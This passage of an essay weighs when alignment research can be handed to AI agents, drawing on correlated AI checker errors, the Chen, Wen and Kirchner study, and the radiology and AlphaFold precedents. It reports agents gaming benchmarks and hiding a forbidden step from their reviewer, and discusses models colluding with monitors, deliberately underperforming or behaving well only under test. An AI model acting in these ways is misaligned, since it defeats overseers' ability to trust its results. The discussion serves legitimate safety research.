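Buying the checker from a different company doesn't help much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same factual claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity as well as from their answers. With one method of reading the internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim hardly changed, going from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method and from 8.4% to 8.9% with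 another. The paper's formula for this rate is p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where r is the error correlation and p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims. For checkers that accept 10% and 5% of false claims, the same drop in correlation would cut joint mistakes from 2.9% to 2.2%, while full independence would cut them to 0.5%.

A developer also can't count on better models to make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

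All these experiments used short questions with known answers, and many of the models are now old. Nobody seems to have measured how correlated AI reviewers' errors are when they review alignment research. The correlation might be lower if reviewers can run their own experiments, or higher if they reason at length, since Kohli found that letting the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike.

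### Would people simply trust AI research less?

Readers of the online summary, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, raised a good objection. One expects people to notice that some AI research is bad and discount all of it, treating millions of AI-written papers like a few thousand human ones. On this view, the main problem is lost productivity, and false confidence is a smaller one.

That is probably how many careful researchers would behave. But a fixed discount on each paper isn't enough if the papers share a mistake. A million such papers, each given a thousandth of the normal weight, would still produce a thousand papers' worth of confidence in something false. Only a discount that grows with the number of similar papers would prevent this, and to apply it people must know which papers are similar. Another reader recalled that, before 2008, analysts priced complex credit products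 using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. The mathematics was fine, but the correlations were wrong once prices fell.

A third reader, who works on verifying physical AI systems, thought part of the task was easier than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. The reader said engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them they have tested, and keep looking for kinds they have left out. This lets them measure whether a system behaves acceptably across those situations. The reader conceded that this approach does not help with combining correlated evidence and cannot show whether a proxy is relevant to alignment.

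### What automated researchers have managed

The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* worked under much kinder conditions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave them ten failures for which public tests already existed:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks, where a user tricks a model into a harmful answer
- prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing
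- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, where a model exploits the letter of its goal
- concealing uncertainty

The 28 human participants were a reasonable comparison group. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. But for three of the seven failures they submitted ideas for, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so beating the best one was not much of an achievement. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the humans.

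The agents' methods also worked beyond the tests they were tuned on. For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on a further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly did well in conversations staged by an automated auditing tool. The agents didn't need people to suggest a direction, since 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't. But the gains did not carry over when the agents tuned their methods on a single benchmark, so the result depended on someone having put together several good tests of the same failure.

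Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge several limitations. Their tests are proxies for how a model behaves in use, and they did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training. They looked for damage to general abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. Leading researchers at AI companies, with more time and better incentives, might have had stronger ideas than the 28 participants. New or rare failures have no benchmark for agents to work on, and some failures may appear only after days of activity, which would make each experiment slow.

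They also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated the benchmark in their training data or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents and the reviewer that confirmed the cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Similar models often make the same mistakes, so the reviewer may have missed some cheating, and the 2.4% rate is best read as a minimum.

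### Do the two papers conflict?

The two papers mostly describe different tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite Bowkis and colleagues as a reason to choose failures with ready-made tests, where a score can show whether a fix works without anyone relying on open-ended judgment. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to optimise alignment metrics early in automation, while people still make most of the important judgments.

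The papers come closest in an experiment that resembles one round of the plan described above. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on the automated alignment audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for around 2,400 training examples. But before deploying such a model, a company would still have to decide what a score of 65% implies about how the model would behave in untested situations. The experiment provides no evidence that AI could make that decision well. METR's finding that models could not design useful evaluations suggests that, for now, AI can't reliably produce the tests either.

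Both papers can be right, and a planner should expect that to be the case for a while. Automated research could be reliable for work on known failures that have several good tests, but not for deciding whether those failures are the ones that matter.

### Could experiments make the arguments checkable?

Carlsmith's essay, which predates both papers, gives a reason to hope that this situation won't last. He thinks research is easiest to check when the result is a number that goes up or down, as in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Other empirical research is harder to check, but people can settle many disputes about it by running another experiment, which isn't possible in conceptual research.

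Whether work counts as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense doesn't depend on how abstract it is. He would not count relativity, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions. His examples in alignment include clarifying threats that nobody can study yet, and drawing up overall strategies and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe).

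Carlsmith hopes that experiments can improve the methods people use to check conceptual work. A company with a large supply of automated empirical researchers could try many ways of using AI to help people review arguments. For instance, it could plant errors in philosophical arguments and see which methods help reviewers find them. It could also study how models trained on checkable problems behave on harder ones, and develop ways to tell from a model's internals whether it is honestly attempting the task. He is cautiously optimistic that people can develop safe AI researchers as good as the best human ones without major conceptual advances that no experiment can test.

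Bowkis and colleagues want much of the same research, but they point out a gap in it. To show that good performance on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones, somebody has to evaluate the uncheckable ones. They propose two substitutes for that evaluation. Researchers could test whether a method brings novices up to the experts' level on problems that experts can judge and novices can't, or they could use finished research that has a known outcome and that the model has not seen.

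Such experiments would make Carlsmith's hope testable, at least up to the level of today's experts. They seem more likely to help with errors in single arguments than with combining evidence. Carlsmith grants that a safety case is partly a conceptual project, because someone has to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. The company with the ten checks went wrong at that step. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more pessimistic, arguing that capabilities research can always fall back on objective measures such as revenue, while alignment ultimately depends on fallible human judgment. The commenter thinks this disadvantage may remain no matter how much effort is spent on it.

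### Would companies assign AI to alignment at all?

Michael Dickens, who advocates slowing AI development, has a separate doubt about whether companies would use automated researchers mainly for alignment. In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, he says many safety plans involve building AI that can do AI research but is not yet an existential threat, then using it to speed up alignment research enormously. Companies already employ many human researchers and have most of them working on capabilities, and he sees no reason why they would treat AI researchers differently. He adds that the leading company will probably have a competitor a few months behind it and can keep saying that it has no time to stop.

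Several of the replies to Dickens argue that alignment could keep up anyway. A company that keeps spending 5% of its resources on alignment will get much more alignment research as AI labour becomes more capable. Capabilities research also needs a lot of computing power, so abundant cheap labour might speed up safety work more than capabilities work. And customers will pay for some kinds of alignment, such as resistance to prompt injection.

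Dickens agrees that 5% might be enough, but thinks it probably won't be. He also notes that Anthropic says it has to build frontier models to do safety research on them, which suggests that alignment will need a growing amount of computing power too. Another commenter worries that companies will fund alignment only where misalignment visibly hinders capabilities.

The growth in OpenAI's safety work this year counts against the bleakest version of Dickens's argument, although a security incident partly caused that growth. The worry about visible misalignment is harder to answer. Failures that annoy customers, like hallucination and prompt injection, also have good benchmarks, and agents can already work on them. A company could therefore spend heavily on automated alignment research, for sound commercial reasons, but put very little of that money into the judgments that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

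### Who would check the results

A company with unreliable automation would need more people who could tell which results to believe, because having more copies of the same AI check them adds little. If the company judged its human researchers by the number of experiments they ran, it would wrongly conclude that it needed fewer of them.

Checking automated research takes a lot of labour. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a survey of scientists who save time by using AI, 46% of whom spend more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output. They still save time overall, but their work may be easier to check than an argument about what a safety test proves. Spending half a day on the code and logs of each of the 1,601 methods in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner would take one person more than three and a half working years. Checking a random hundred would be feasible and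 give a rough idea of how common cheating was, but it would miss most individual cases.

Human reviewers also miss many errors. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters had planted in manuscripts, and training them helped little. If each reviewer finds 30% of the errors, and their misses are independent, three reviewers will together find about two thirds. People share blind spots too, but Kohli estimates that panels of human judges are about twice as independent as the AI panel. Human reviewers are therefore worth adding even where they are no more accurate than the AI, especially if their training and methods differ.

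They also have to know the subject. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* compares people who hand alignment over to AI with a client who hires an expert without understanding the problem. Such a client doesn't know what to ask for or what is possible, and hiring a better expert doesn't solve this. If agents take over the ten-person team's experiments but hide their mistakes, the team will therefore have fewer experiments to run and many more to check. A funder who compared the team's output with the agents' would see ten expensive people working slowly, but not the errors they caught.

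## What is lost if people move too early?

Suppose the funder acts on that comparison and closes the team at the start of 2027. Its ten members move into policy and teaching. The funder expects agents to take over the experiments within months. But the agents aren't good enough until 2029, the late end of the range for specified execution, so nobody does the work for two years.

The work a team skips by moving too early would be cheap to do later. At the hourly rates in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents could do the team's two years of work for about $160,000 instead of $6 million. Researchers in 2029 will also know more about which experiments are worth running, so they may not want to run all the ones the team had planned.

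But a result that arrives in 2029 can't help a company decide whether to deploy a model in 2028. The company has to judge the model with the tests and training methods available at the time. If nobody finds a flaw that the team would have found in one of those tests, the company could clear a misaligned model, and that model may then help assess its successors. The harm from moving early therefore depends more on which decisions needed the missing results than on how many experiments go undone.

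### Research that waits on other research

Some projects consist of steps that must be done in order, a property Ord calls serial depth. A hypothetical project might have eight such steps, each of which takes people six months. Starting a project like this late can substantially delay its completion even if agents are cheap, depending on how much faster they get through each step.

| | People start now | Everyone waits for agents | Delay caused by waiting |
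|---|---|---|---|
| Agents arrive in 2 years and need a month per step | done in 2 years 4 months | done in 2 years 8 months | 4 months |
| Agents arrive in 5 years and need a month per step | done in 4 years | done in 5 years 8 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Agents arrive in 2 years but need six months per step | done in 4 years | done in 6 years | 2 years |

If agents come soon and work fast, two years of human effort bring the result forward by only four months. The effort is worth much more if agents are late, or if the research includes a step that takes six months whoever does it, such as tracking how people's use of a model changes over that time. One reader of *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), an online essay, gave the example of ageing research, which mostly collects data on very slow processes. AI can take over such a project more easily if people have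 already been collecting data for years. Another reader warned that AI might increase the number of steps researchers can do in parallel faster than it increases the speed of steps that must be done in sequence.

Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment research has this structure. The agents in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried out whole methods in hours, so the four-month figure is probably more accurate for experiments on small models.

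### Unfinished work as directions for AI

The essay defends research that people have no hope of finishing before AI takes over. Its main examples are decision theory and agent foundations, the abstract study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them. If automation is near, the obvious advice is to drop such work for something that produces results sooner.

*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues for continuing long-horizon research even if AI may soon automate it. Once AI researchers arrive, somebody has to decide what they should work on, and people can only point them towards ideas that someone has already made reasonably clear. An incomplete theory is enough, because people can hand it over and ask for the rest. Without one, they must rely more on the AI's own judgment about which questions matter. So it's worth making as much partial progress as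 possible in the time that remains, even on a problem that would take people decades.

This argument is stronger if automation is unreliable, because people who ask a precise question have to take less of the answer on trust. But it gives little support to the ten-person team's original plan. One commenter concluded from it that researchers should put off engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort. Human directions may not help much on well-measured problems anyway, since Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents did about as well without a human idea to start from. The argument is about questions that have no score to improve, and nobody has run a similar comparison on those.

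Several commenters thought the essay proved too little. One agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Such research also takes time away from testing current models and from governance. If that guess is right, and fast and slow automation are equally likely, the expected value of the research is 55% of what it would be if automation were certain to be slow. That is a large cut, but it justifies abandoning the research only if the alternatives are nearly as good or become more valuable when time is short, as the commenter thinks they do.

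The same commenter worried that people would hand over wrong ideas. If today's agent foundations research is misguided, thousands of AI researchers could entrench its mistakes, so it might be better to give them less but better guidance, perhaps about methods of verification. Another reader similarly thought it most useful to prepare a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work at all. Both suggestions still require people to do conceptual work now. But they are also reasons not to keep a theorist on a favourite agenda merely because an AI might finish it one day. The first commenter suspected that some theorists like the essay because it seems to justify doing that.

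A good agenda is useful only if someone gives it to the agents. One commenter expected company leaders to decide what their AI workforce studies, so researchers with unusual ideas would first have to win credibility with them. Another replied that the leaders hardly matter, because companies sell access to models close to their best and anyone can use those models to pursue their own agenda. Others answered that the companies also have most of the computing power, and might keep it for themselves, or stop selling their best models, once AI speeds up research enough. The essay's argument is therefore weakest for outside researchers whose ideas nobody at the companies takes seriously. Moving into a job with influence over the agents might do more for their agenda than another year of work on it.

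### Fewer mentors, and later fewer researchers

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS, which runs a research fellowship in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. His report, *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*, describes a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Money often doesn't help, because a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of mentoring drops. Organisations that cannot spare a mentor hire people who hardly need one, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda.

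Teichman concludes that AI may raise the standard beginners have to meet, even though it can write their code and explain what they don't understand. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising questions and scope projects without constant guidance. Demand at the time was still strongest for what MATS calls Iterators, who quickly run experiments on an established agenda. But most of the technical organisations thought that Connectors, who create new research directions, would become more valuable within two years.

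The report gives employers' impressions, without a count of how many held each view. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and spoke to fewer people in governance. It also trains researchers, so it has some stake in a shortage of them. Employers in most fields would like to hire people who are already good at the job. Interviews also can't show how much more research the field would do with another twenty mentors. The previous report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* by yams, Jones and colleagues, drew on 31 interviews in 2024. When a reader asked how well its predictions had held up, the reply was that nobody had specifically checked, though they seemed to have the direction right.

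*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a literature review on hiring in the field, reaches the same conclusion about mentors. It relies heavily on Teichman's interviews, so it is only partly independent evidence. It adds that research managers are especially hard to find. With around 2,000 research fellows in training this year, the field is unlikely to run out of applicants, but it could run out of posts in which they learn to supervise others.

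An organisation that expects agents to do its junior work has a sensible reason to cut junior posts. If most organisations do so, the field will train few future mentors. A simple model with illustrative figures shows how long the effect takes to appear. The field starts with 100 senior researchers, a tenth of whom leave each year. Every five seniors can take on one new junior a year, so the field hires 20. After four years, half of each intake become seniors and the other half leave. The ten new seniors each year replace the ten who leave, so the number stays at 100.

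| Seniors at the start of | No change | No juniors hired in 2027 and 2028 | 20 seniors move to policy in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 2030 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| 2031 | 100 | 90 | 85 |
| 2032 | 100 | 81 | 85 |
| 2035 | 100 | 85 | 85 |

Pausing junior hiring for two years eventually reduces the number of seniors by as much as moving 20 of them out at once. Everybody would notice the 20 departures, but the hiring pause doesn't affect the number of seniors until the start of 2031, two years after it ends. The number then stays near 85 because, with fewer seniors, the field can't train as many juniors.

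The real field could recover better than this. It has been growing by about a fifth a year, it can recruit experienced people from elsewhere in machine learning, and seniors could supervise extra juniors for a while, though less well. AI tutors might also let each senior train more people. And if AI takes over strategic judgment by 2031, a shortage of seniors won't matter much. But the previous table of dates gives a range of 2028 to 2050 or later for that, so a funder who cuts junior posts today is betting that it will happen early in that range.

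### Losing the ability to check

People who leave technical work also stop learning what a broken experiment looks like, and what they know will be about models that companies have since replaced. Junior researchers who were never hired don't gain that knowledge at all.

MATS found a version of this problem in software engineering at AI companies. Experienced engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code and tell it what to fix. Junior engineers often accept the code and build on it until someone has to rewrite the whole thing. Bad code tends to cause trouble eventually, but a wrong conclusion about a model's goals might not do so until it is too late. If research works the same way, having fewer people run experiments in 2027 would leave fewer who can judge AI-run experiments in 2030.

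Experience alone doesn't protect people, though. In a 2004 trial described in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with software that marked suspicious areas. They found barely half of the cancers, while another group that read the same films without the software found 68%. The difference was greatest for cancers that the software had missed, apparently because many doctors assumed that an unmarked film was clear. A 2011 review of studies found that clinicians who received wrong advice from a computer were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than those who received no advice.

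Both results show that skilled people can check less well when they see the machine's answer first, though those systems were primitive and neither result shows that skills fade with disuse. An organisation that kept all its alignment researchers but had them only approve agents' work could therefore still lose much of the judgment it was paying for. In the same field, adding a second human reader caught more cancers and slightly reduced false alarms, while adding the software caught no more cancers and increased false alarms. This fits the earlier evidence that people are useful checkers partly because they make different mistakes.

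### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than them within five years. A longer quotation in Inside Story has him adding that it might take ten, but that there were already plenty of radiologists.

AI tools for reading scans did arrive quickly. Works in Progress describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and by 2025 the US regulator had cleared over 700 radiology models. Yet *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the US grew by about 10% in the decade after Hinton's remark. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and a recruiting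 platform counted 7,469 open job postings in May 2026.

In the Works in Progress article, Deena Mousa gives several reasons. Most of the models detected one condition in one kind of image, and their accuracy could drop by 20 percentage points at a new hospital. Malpractice insurers often refused to cover diagnoses that no doctor had reviewed. Radiologists also do other work. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, although one reader pointed out that the rest included meals, teaching and surgical procedures, so interpretation makes up a larger share of a typical radiologist's actual work.

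Making scans faster also led doctors to order more of them. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one in Vancouver got through 98% more CT work within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs, and imaging use per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

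The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton has since said he was thinking too narrowly about image analysis and was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether AI would learn to read scans. But whether hospitals should stop training radiologists depended on insurance, payment rules, the rest of the job and the demand for scans, which were outside his expertise.

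The training programmes ignored him, but we can estimate what would have happened if they had stopped admitting trainees in 2017. Training takes at least five years, so hospitals would have noticed nothing until 2022. Assuming about 1,000 trainees a year, a little below the recent number, the US would have had 5,000 fewer radiologists by 2026, on top of the present shortage.

Warnings about AI may have put some students off radiology. Applicants for diagnostic radiology posts fell from 2,014 in 2023 to 1,741 in 2026 while the number of posts rose, according to RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026). Francis Deng, a radiologist and former board member of the national matching programme, thinks uncertainty about AI may be part of the reason, but says interest in the specialty has always fluctuated. Hospitals still filled 97.6% of the posts, so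 the decline has hardly affected how many people they train.

Hinton's prediction may also be coming true around the end of his ten years. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first European certificate for AI that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without any radiologist looking at them. Every scan the AI doesn't classify as clearly normal still goes to a radiologist. But about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, by the company's estimate, so this could in time remove a great deal of work. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that the main study behind the certificate tested radiologists reading with AI support, not AI working alone. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes the head of New York City's public hospitals as saying that AI could already replace a great many radiologists,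 though the column disagrees with him.

Alignment researchers have much less protection than radiologists. US public health insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, whereas an AI company can let agents take over its experiments once it thinks they are ready. The tools that disappointed hospitals were also far narrower than today's research agents. In these respects alignment research may be closer to content moderation, where machines make 94% of the decisions on Facebook, according to Works in Progress. Demand for alignment researchers' work also may not grow as demand for scans did. Cheaper experiments should lead to more experiments and more results that need checking, but a handful of funders and companies decide whether to pay people to check them.

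Radiology is therefore poor evidence that alignment researchers will keep their jobs. It is better evidence for Gans's distinction, which also applies to the ten-person team. The funder could be exactly right about when agents will be able to run the team's experiments and still be wrong to close the team, if its members were also training juniors or catching errors that the agents missed.

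## What is lost if people move too late?

The funder could also keep the team running experiments for too long. Suppose agents can run them well from the start of 2027, the early end of the range for that kind of work, but the team carries on until the end of 2028. The funder would be paying people for results that agents could have produced at a small fraction of the cost. The results would still be useful, so the main loss would be the researchers' time. Ten people who can recognise a broken experiment would spend two years on work that no longer needs them. When agents become available in bulk, the team would have no projects written up for them and no tests to score their output.

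### Preparing for automated researchers

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn lists many things a team could do in advance. He wants safety teams to build procedures that can use a new model on the day it comes out, much as a coding assistant improves overnight when its maker swaps in a better model. One of his examples is monitoring, where one AI system watches another for harmful actions. Before the new model arrives, the team writes tests of whether it would collude with the system it is meant to watch, finds a way to detect deliberate underperformance, and sets up automated attacks on its defences. The team can then put the model to work as soon as it passes, or as soon as they have shown that an older, trusted model can watch it.

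Some of this work has to happen in a particular order. A model that detects it is being tested may behave well only during the test, so researchers need to measure test awareness before they can trust their other results.

Automated researchers also need benchmarks to improve against. The agents in the Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner had public benchmarks for every failure they worked on. According to Africa, researchers at Google DeepMind needed benchmarks and datasets for their work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides to help a judge find the flaws. Their progress was slow despite strong teams and access to automation, and the juries' verdicts turned out to be too correlated. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), asks people to build more benchmarks. It calls for tests on tasks that people lack the expertise, money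 or time to evaluate, and tests against models that might try to deceive their overseers. People will have to design most of these for now, since METR found AI-designed evaluations useless.

Hobbhahn also suggests that researchers spend part of their time specifying projects instead of carrying them out, at least in areas where he expects automation to be strong. This works best for projects that many agents can run in parallel. It is less useful when each step depends on the result of the last, because researchers can't specify the later steps in advance.

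Recording failed experiments is another kind of preparation. The forecast that rated ten research areas on seven factors recommends that safety researchers release their internal notes and failures, and even transcripts of brainstorming sessions, so that AI can learn from them. In January 2023, *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* had already proposed collecting such data. Agents that know only the published successes may repeat what people have tried and dropped. Recording failures is particularly hard to do late, because a team that waits until 2029 to write down why it abandoned an approach in 2026 will probably have forgotten.

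Other preparations may not last. *Automating AI Safety* proposes making the documentation of safety software easier for coding agents to use, and testing which information helps them most. This is helpful today, but a better model may not need the improved documentation. *Building AI Research Fleets* argues that the harder problem is organisational. It compares research automation to the industrial revolution, which split craft work into specialised, repeatable tasks rather than building machines to do a craftsman's whole job. A research group that learns to divide its work this way could continue to do so when the models change.

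Preparing for automation takes people away from research that could help now, and the people best able to write a test for deception are senior researchers who are also in demand on other projects. If two of the team's ten members spent 2027 and 2028 preparing, the team would give up four person-years of research. If agents then arrived at the end of 2028 and the preparation let the team use them six months sooner, the agents would have to do the work of at least eight people during those six months to make up for the lost research. If there were only a one in four chance that the preparation would still be useful by then, they would have to do the work of at least 32 people to make up for it on average.

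The six-month estimate may be too low. One person building such systems outside the AI companies guessed that setting up the infrastructure could take over two years, though future agents could build much of it themselves. Agents could easily run as many experiments as 32 people but might not produce as many checked results, so preparation that makes checking faster is probably the most valuable.

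### Would the same tools speed up capabilities research?

A system that runs alignment experiments can usually run other experiments too. According to the seven-factor forecast, building such tools carries a significant risk of speeding up capabilities research, but they would help safety research much more.

That seems right for most of the preparation described here. AI companies already have strong reasons to automate their own research and are spending heavily on it, so another general tool for running experiments, built by a small outside group, would add little. A set of written alignment projects or a record of failed attempts to detect deception would add even less.

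Scored tests are a harder case because, as Hobbhahn points out, the procedure for generating them can also generate training environments with slight changes. Developers could use some of these to make models more capable as well as better behaved. A safety group can reduce this risk by working first on tests specific to misalignment and leaving general research tools to the companies. Hobbhahn also wants developers to let defensive teams use new systems first, but outside groups can't impose that.

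### Has the field already been slow?

Coordinal Research, which builds automated research tools, says AI safety is lagging behind in adopting automation. It made this claim in a funding request, so it has a financial interest in it, and nobody appears to have compared how quickly safety and capabilities researchers adopt the same tools. Nobody seems to have counted the alignment projects that a newer model made pointless, either. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents beat human ideas that had taken people a day at most, so little work was lost.

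Google DeepMind's debate research is better evidence, since missing benchmarks delayed a strong team that had automation available. It shows the harm of being unprepared in one area. There is no comparable case of a whole research group that clearly regretted staying in technical work too long.

People who prepared very early might also have regretted it, because tools designed around the models of January 2023 would have needed replacing several times by now. Notes on failed experiments from that month would still be usable, though.

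### Training for tasks that disappear

Newcomers who spend years in training have more to lose than those who take short courses. Someone who learns to run specified experiments on a fellowship of a few months can use the skill immediately, and may have a year or two before agents take over the work. A student who begins a five-year doctorate in late 2026 will finish in 2031, after the whole range of dates for AI taking over specified execution. If the doctorate mostly taught her to carry out other people's designs, she will have trained for a job that AI does. What she learned about choosing experiments should stay useful for longer.

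In July 2021, students on a crystallography course were learning to determine the shapes of proteins by experiment when Google DeepMind released a database of shapes predicted by its AI system AlphaFold. According to *Whither structural biologists?*, published by the International Union of Crystallography, the news made some of them question their choice of study or career.

### What AlphaFold replaced

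A protein's shape helps determine what it does in a cell and how a drug might act on it. Finding one shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. In late 2020, AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy in a contest for predicting protein shapes. A free database of AlphaFold's predictions had 365,000 entries in 2021 and over 200 million a year later.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after AlphaFold's release, laboratories kept adding experimental structures to the public archive, the Protein Data Bank, at almost the same rate up to early 2024. They weren't just finishing old projects, because over 60% of the structures deposited near the end of that period came from data collected after the release. The leading journals also kept publishing their work at similar rates.

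AlphaFold changed how researchers did the experiments. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work out the protein's shape from the resulting pattern. This is much easier if they can start from a similar shape. That shape used to come from an earlier experiment, but now it could come from an AlphaFold prediction. By early 2024, researchers had used AlphaFold predictions to solve over half of the structures that had no similar experimental structure, counting only those solved from a reported starting model.

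The predictions also left researchers plenty to find out. Terwilliger and colleagues, cited by Hill and Stein, estimated that AlphaFold misplaced about 10% of the amino acids, a protein's building blocks, that it had placed with very high confidence. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while researchers often want the shape the protein takes when bound to a drug or another protein. But Hill and Stein warn that established scientists may simply prefer to keep doing what they are good at, even when the experiments add little.

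In a later survey of structural biologists, the share of time spent determining structures had fallen from 47% to 40%, and only 6% always or usually trusted predictions enough to skip experimental checks. The results appear in *What Was AlphaFold?*, an essay by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a professors' group that is very critical of the AI industry.

Mohnen and Gans (2026) estimate in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that AlphaFold raised the number of new experimental structures by 41% for proteins it predicts with high confidence throughout. Further work on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%, but the number of first structures did not rise. Laboratories produced more structures of proteins in unusual shapes or bound to other molecules, which AlphaFold could not supply. Hill and Stein saw no comparable jump in the total number of structures, but the 41%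 comes from comparing proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts poorly.

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) finds that a long decline in the study of novel proteins halted after AlphaFold's release, whereas Mohnen and Gans find fewer structures from new protein families. Sun and colleagues compare the field with its own earlier trend, so the two results rest on different assumptions about what would have happened without AlphaFold. Both results suggest that within a few years experimentalists changed which proteins they studied.

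Researchers also adopted AlphaFold quickly. By 2024, about three years after its public release, 20.5% of new structures came from papers that cited it, although citations are an imperfect measure of use. Sun and colleagues found that uptake was already levelling off.

AlphaFold came much closer to replacing the work of people who predicted protein structures by computer. Greener (2025), who works in that field, recalls wondering what the contest result meant for it. Many of his colleagues turned to studying and adapting AlphaFold, building language models for proteins, or designing new proteins. The contest struggled to get funding until Google helped. Greener regrets that the field spent so long trying to obtain all the structures and thought too little about what it would do with them.

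Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which studies fertilisation in zebrafish, could use AlphaFold quickly because it already had a precise question and the means to test the answer. As Hill and Stein recount, the group had found a protein on the egg that was essential for fertilisation, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions helped them form a hypothesis about three sperm proteins, and they then tested it by experiment.

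The experimentalists were also prepared, although not for AI. Software for working from a starting structure had existed since the early 2000s, so they could use AlphaFold's predictions in a procedure they already had. This is close to the pipeline Hobbhahn recommends. AlphaFold was trained on structures that laboratories had been sharing since the 1970s, and a prediction contest dating from 1994 gave its developers a clear target. The adjustment, which took a few years, relied on shared data and tests that had taken decades to build.

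### What can late movers catch up on?

The protein case supports the claim that people can learn to use a new tool after it arrives. Laboratories could also hire people with some of the skills they lacked. Hill and Stein cite a study by Cavalli, which found that protein-prediction labs run by life scientists hired more computer scientists after the first AlphaFold in 2018. An alignment researcher who ignored agents until 2028 could probably learn to direct them in weeks, particularly if they become easier to use. Learning to judge their results would take longer because research agents don't reliably flag their weak conclusions, whereas AlphaFold gives each prediction a confidence score that is usually informative.

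Alignment researchers may also have less time to adjust than structural biologists did. Hobbhahn thinks a period of three months to three years could largely determine whether AI is the best or worst technology people have ever built. If he is right, a field that adapted as fast as structural biology could still miss most of the time when its work mattered.

Automating research would not shorten every kind of preparation. Hobbhahn expects individual improvements to hardware and physical security to take months or years, and expects the same of changes to how an organisation behaves. If a safety method requires a large training run, the company's leaders have to give it computing power that everyone else wants too. A researcher who has spent two years earning their trust is more likely to get that computing power than a newcomer with a good proposal.

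Policy work has similar delays, and its deadlines don't depend on progress in research automation. Candidates in the November 2026 US midterms had to decide what to say about AI before the vote, and a researcher who moves into policy now is too late to advise them. Before the election, some people in AI advocacy argued that the politics of 2026 would shape what candidates run on in 2028, so missing the chance to advise candidates in 2026 could matter for years.

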